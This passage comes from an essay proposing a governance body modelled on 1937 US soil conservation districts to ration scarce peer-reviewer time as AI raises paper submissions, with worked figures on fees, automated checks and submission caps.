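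Users find it harder to vote sensibly or get a quick hearing when there are many of them. If a million people can submit, few will study a proposed rule, and the heaviest users have the most reason to vote. Splitting the group into smaller fields helps as long as most people stay in one field.

When users are spread around the world, no single government can recognise the group or enforce its penalties. One country's competition authority might allow rival publishers to agree on a fee, while another might treat the agreement as price-fixing. A rule that suits well-funded universities may also be wrong for researchers elsewhere.

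A licensed profession avoids several of these problems. A medical board knows its members, can inspect their work and can withdraw a licence. It could require every practice that uses AI to keep training beginners. But professionals gain when the law reserves work for them, and clients who would prefer a cheaper AI service usually have no vote. Such a rule should therefore be based on evidence that skills are declining, and people outside the profession should have a say in it.

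### A district for reviewers' time

The soil conservation districts of 1937 are a more detailed model, although they hardly ever used their compulsory powers. A similar body could govern a hypothetical research field that receives 5,000 papers a month. Each paper needs two reviews, so the field needs 10,000 reviews a month, but its reviewers are willing to write only 8,000.

Anyone who had recently submitted to or reviewed for a journal in the field would belong to the district. Twenty-five of these people could petition to create it, as under USDA's model law. That law provided for new districts, rather than extra powers for counties, so that one district could cover all the land that needed managing together. For the same reason, this district should include every journal that relies on the same reviewers, whoever publishes it.

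Members would elect three supervisors, and an outside committee would appoint two more to represent readers and new researchers. A rule would need a simple majority, rather than the 90% that some states required for soil rules. Established authors might vote to keep newcomers out, so any limit would have to be the same for everyone.

**Technical help.** The district would give all its journals software that checked references and reran code. If these checks sent 15% of papers back to their authors for correction, the remaining 4,250 would need 8,500 reviews. The shortage would fall from 2,000 reviews to 500.

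**Subsidy.** A fee of $10 per submission would cover the $50,000 a month needed for 500 extra reviews at $100 each. The soil districts could not levy taxes, and Phelps reports that policymakers expected most of them to be reluctant to tax themselves anyway. Research funders could also help by paying publication costs only at journals that followed the district's rules. Farm payments with similar conditions probably did more for the soil than the districts' own regulations.

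**Last-resort powers.** If the shortage persisted, the district could cap submissions per author. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Soil Conservation District Law* of 1937 provided for enforcing land-use rules, but after a decade no county in the state had written any. The cap should therefore take effect automatically when reviewers accept too few invitations. The district could also have a careless paper checked at its author's expense, much as soil supervisors could treat a neglected field and bill the farmer. An appeals board could exempt a laboratory that produced many good papers.

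The model law bound every farmer inside the boundary, but a voluntary group of journals can't bind a journal that refuses to join. A journal outside the group could use the same reviewers and charge no fee. Members could deny it their software and reviewer lists, but that might not deter a journal with enough prestige.

The subsidy would also become expensive if AI kept increasing the number of papers. With 10,000 submissions a month and the same reviewers, the district would have to buy 9,000 extra reviews, and the fee would rise from $10 to $90. Members would then have to choose between a strict cap and letting AI do much of the reviewing.

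A district would be much harder to set up for job applications. Applicants rarely know one another, change from month to month and have no common organisation through which to vote. Employers could organise more easily, but they would be making rules for applicants who had no say.
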